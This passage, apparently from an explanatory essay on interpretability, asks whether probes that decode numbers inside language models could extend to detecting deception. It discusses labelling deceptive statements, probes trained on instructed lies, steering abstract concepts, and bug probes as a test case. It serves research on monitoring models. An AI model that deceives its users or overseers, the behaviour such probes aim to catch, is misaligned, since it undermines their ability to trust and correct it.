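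Numbers are also easy to label. Štefánik and colleagues could draw on about 700,000 passages because the text shows which number it contains. Labelling deception is harder because someone has to judge whether a statement was meant to mislead. Telling a model to lie and training a probe on the results would be easier, but the probe could fail badly in ordinary use, as the probes trained on artificial sums did. The researchers solved this problem for numbers by training on natural text, but doing the same for deception would first require a reliable way to recognise it in such text.

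Interventions are also harder to judge for concepts like deception than for numbers. Researchers who change the last digit of an input know exactly how the sum should change, but if they suppress a supposed deception feature and the model seems more honest, they may instead have made it more cautious or less fluent. Wu and colleagues found that concrete concepts such as objects, people and cities were easier to steer than abstract ones, but they tested only 24 concepts.

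There is still a reasonable case for optimism, because poor results for abstract concepts may come from unsuitable tools. Number embeddings also seemed imprecise when researchers used simple linear probes, but turned out to be very accurate once the probes allowed for waves. The wave probe of Štefánik and colleagues also worked for months and days of the week. When they trained it on all but one item at a time, it identified 11 of the 12 months and 6 of the 7 days in every model they tested. It always missed the first item in the list, even when they reversed the order, so the error probably came from the probe. But months and days are also short, ordered lists, so this result extends only slightly beyond numbers.

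The evidence from Huh and colleagues covers a much wider range of subjects, because the images and captions come from across Wikipedia. If agreement between models about which things are similar keeps growing as models improve, it might eventually extend to abstract concepts too. However, the overlap is still small, and two models that treat the same things as similar may not use a concept in the same way.

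The checks are not specific to numbers, so researchers could try them on concepts that are easy to verify but have no known geometry, such as whether a program contains a certain type of bug. If a bug probe passed them in several models and on ordinary code, that would be better evidence about the prospects for detecting deception than another success with digits.
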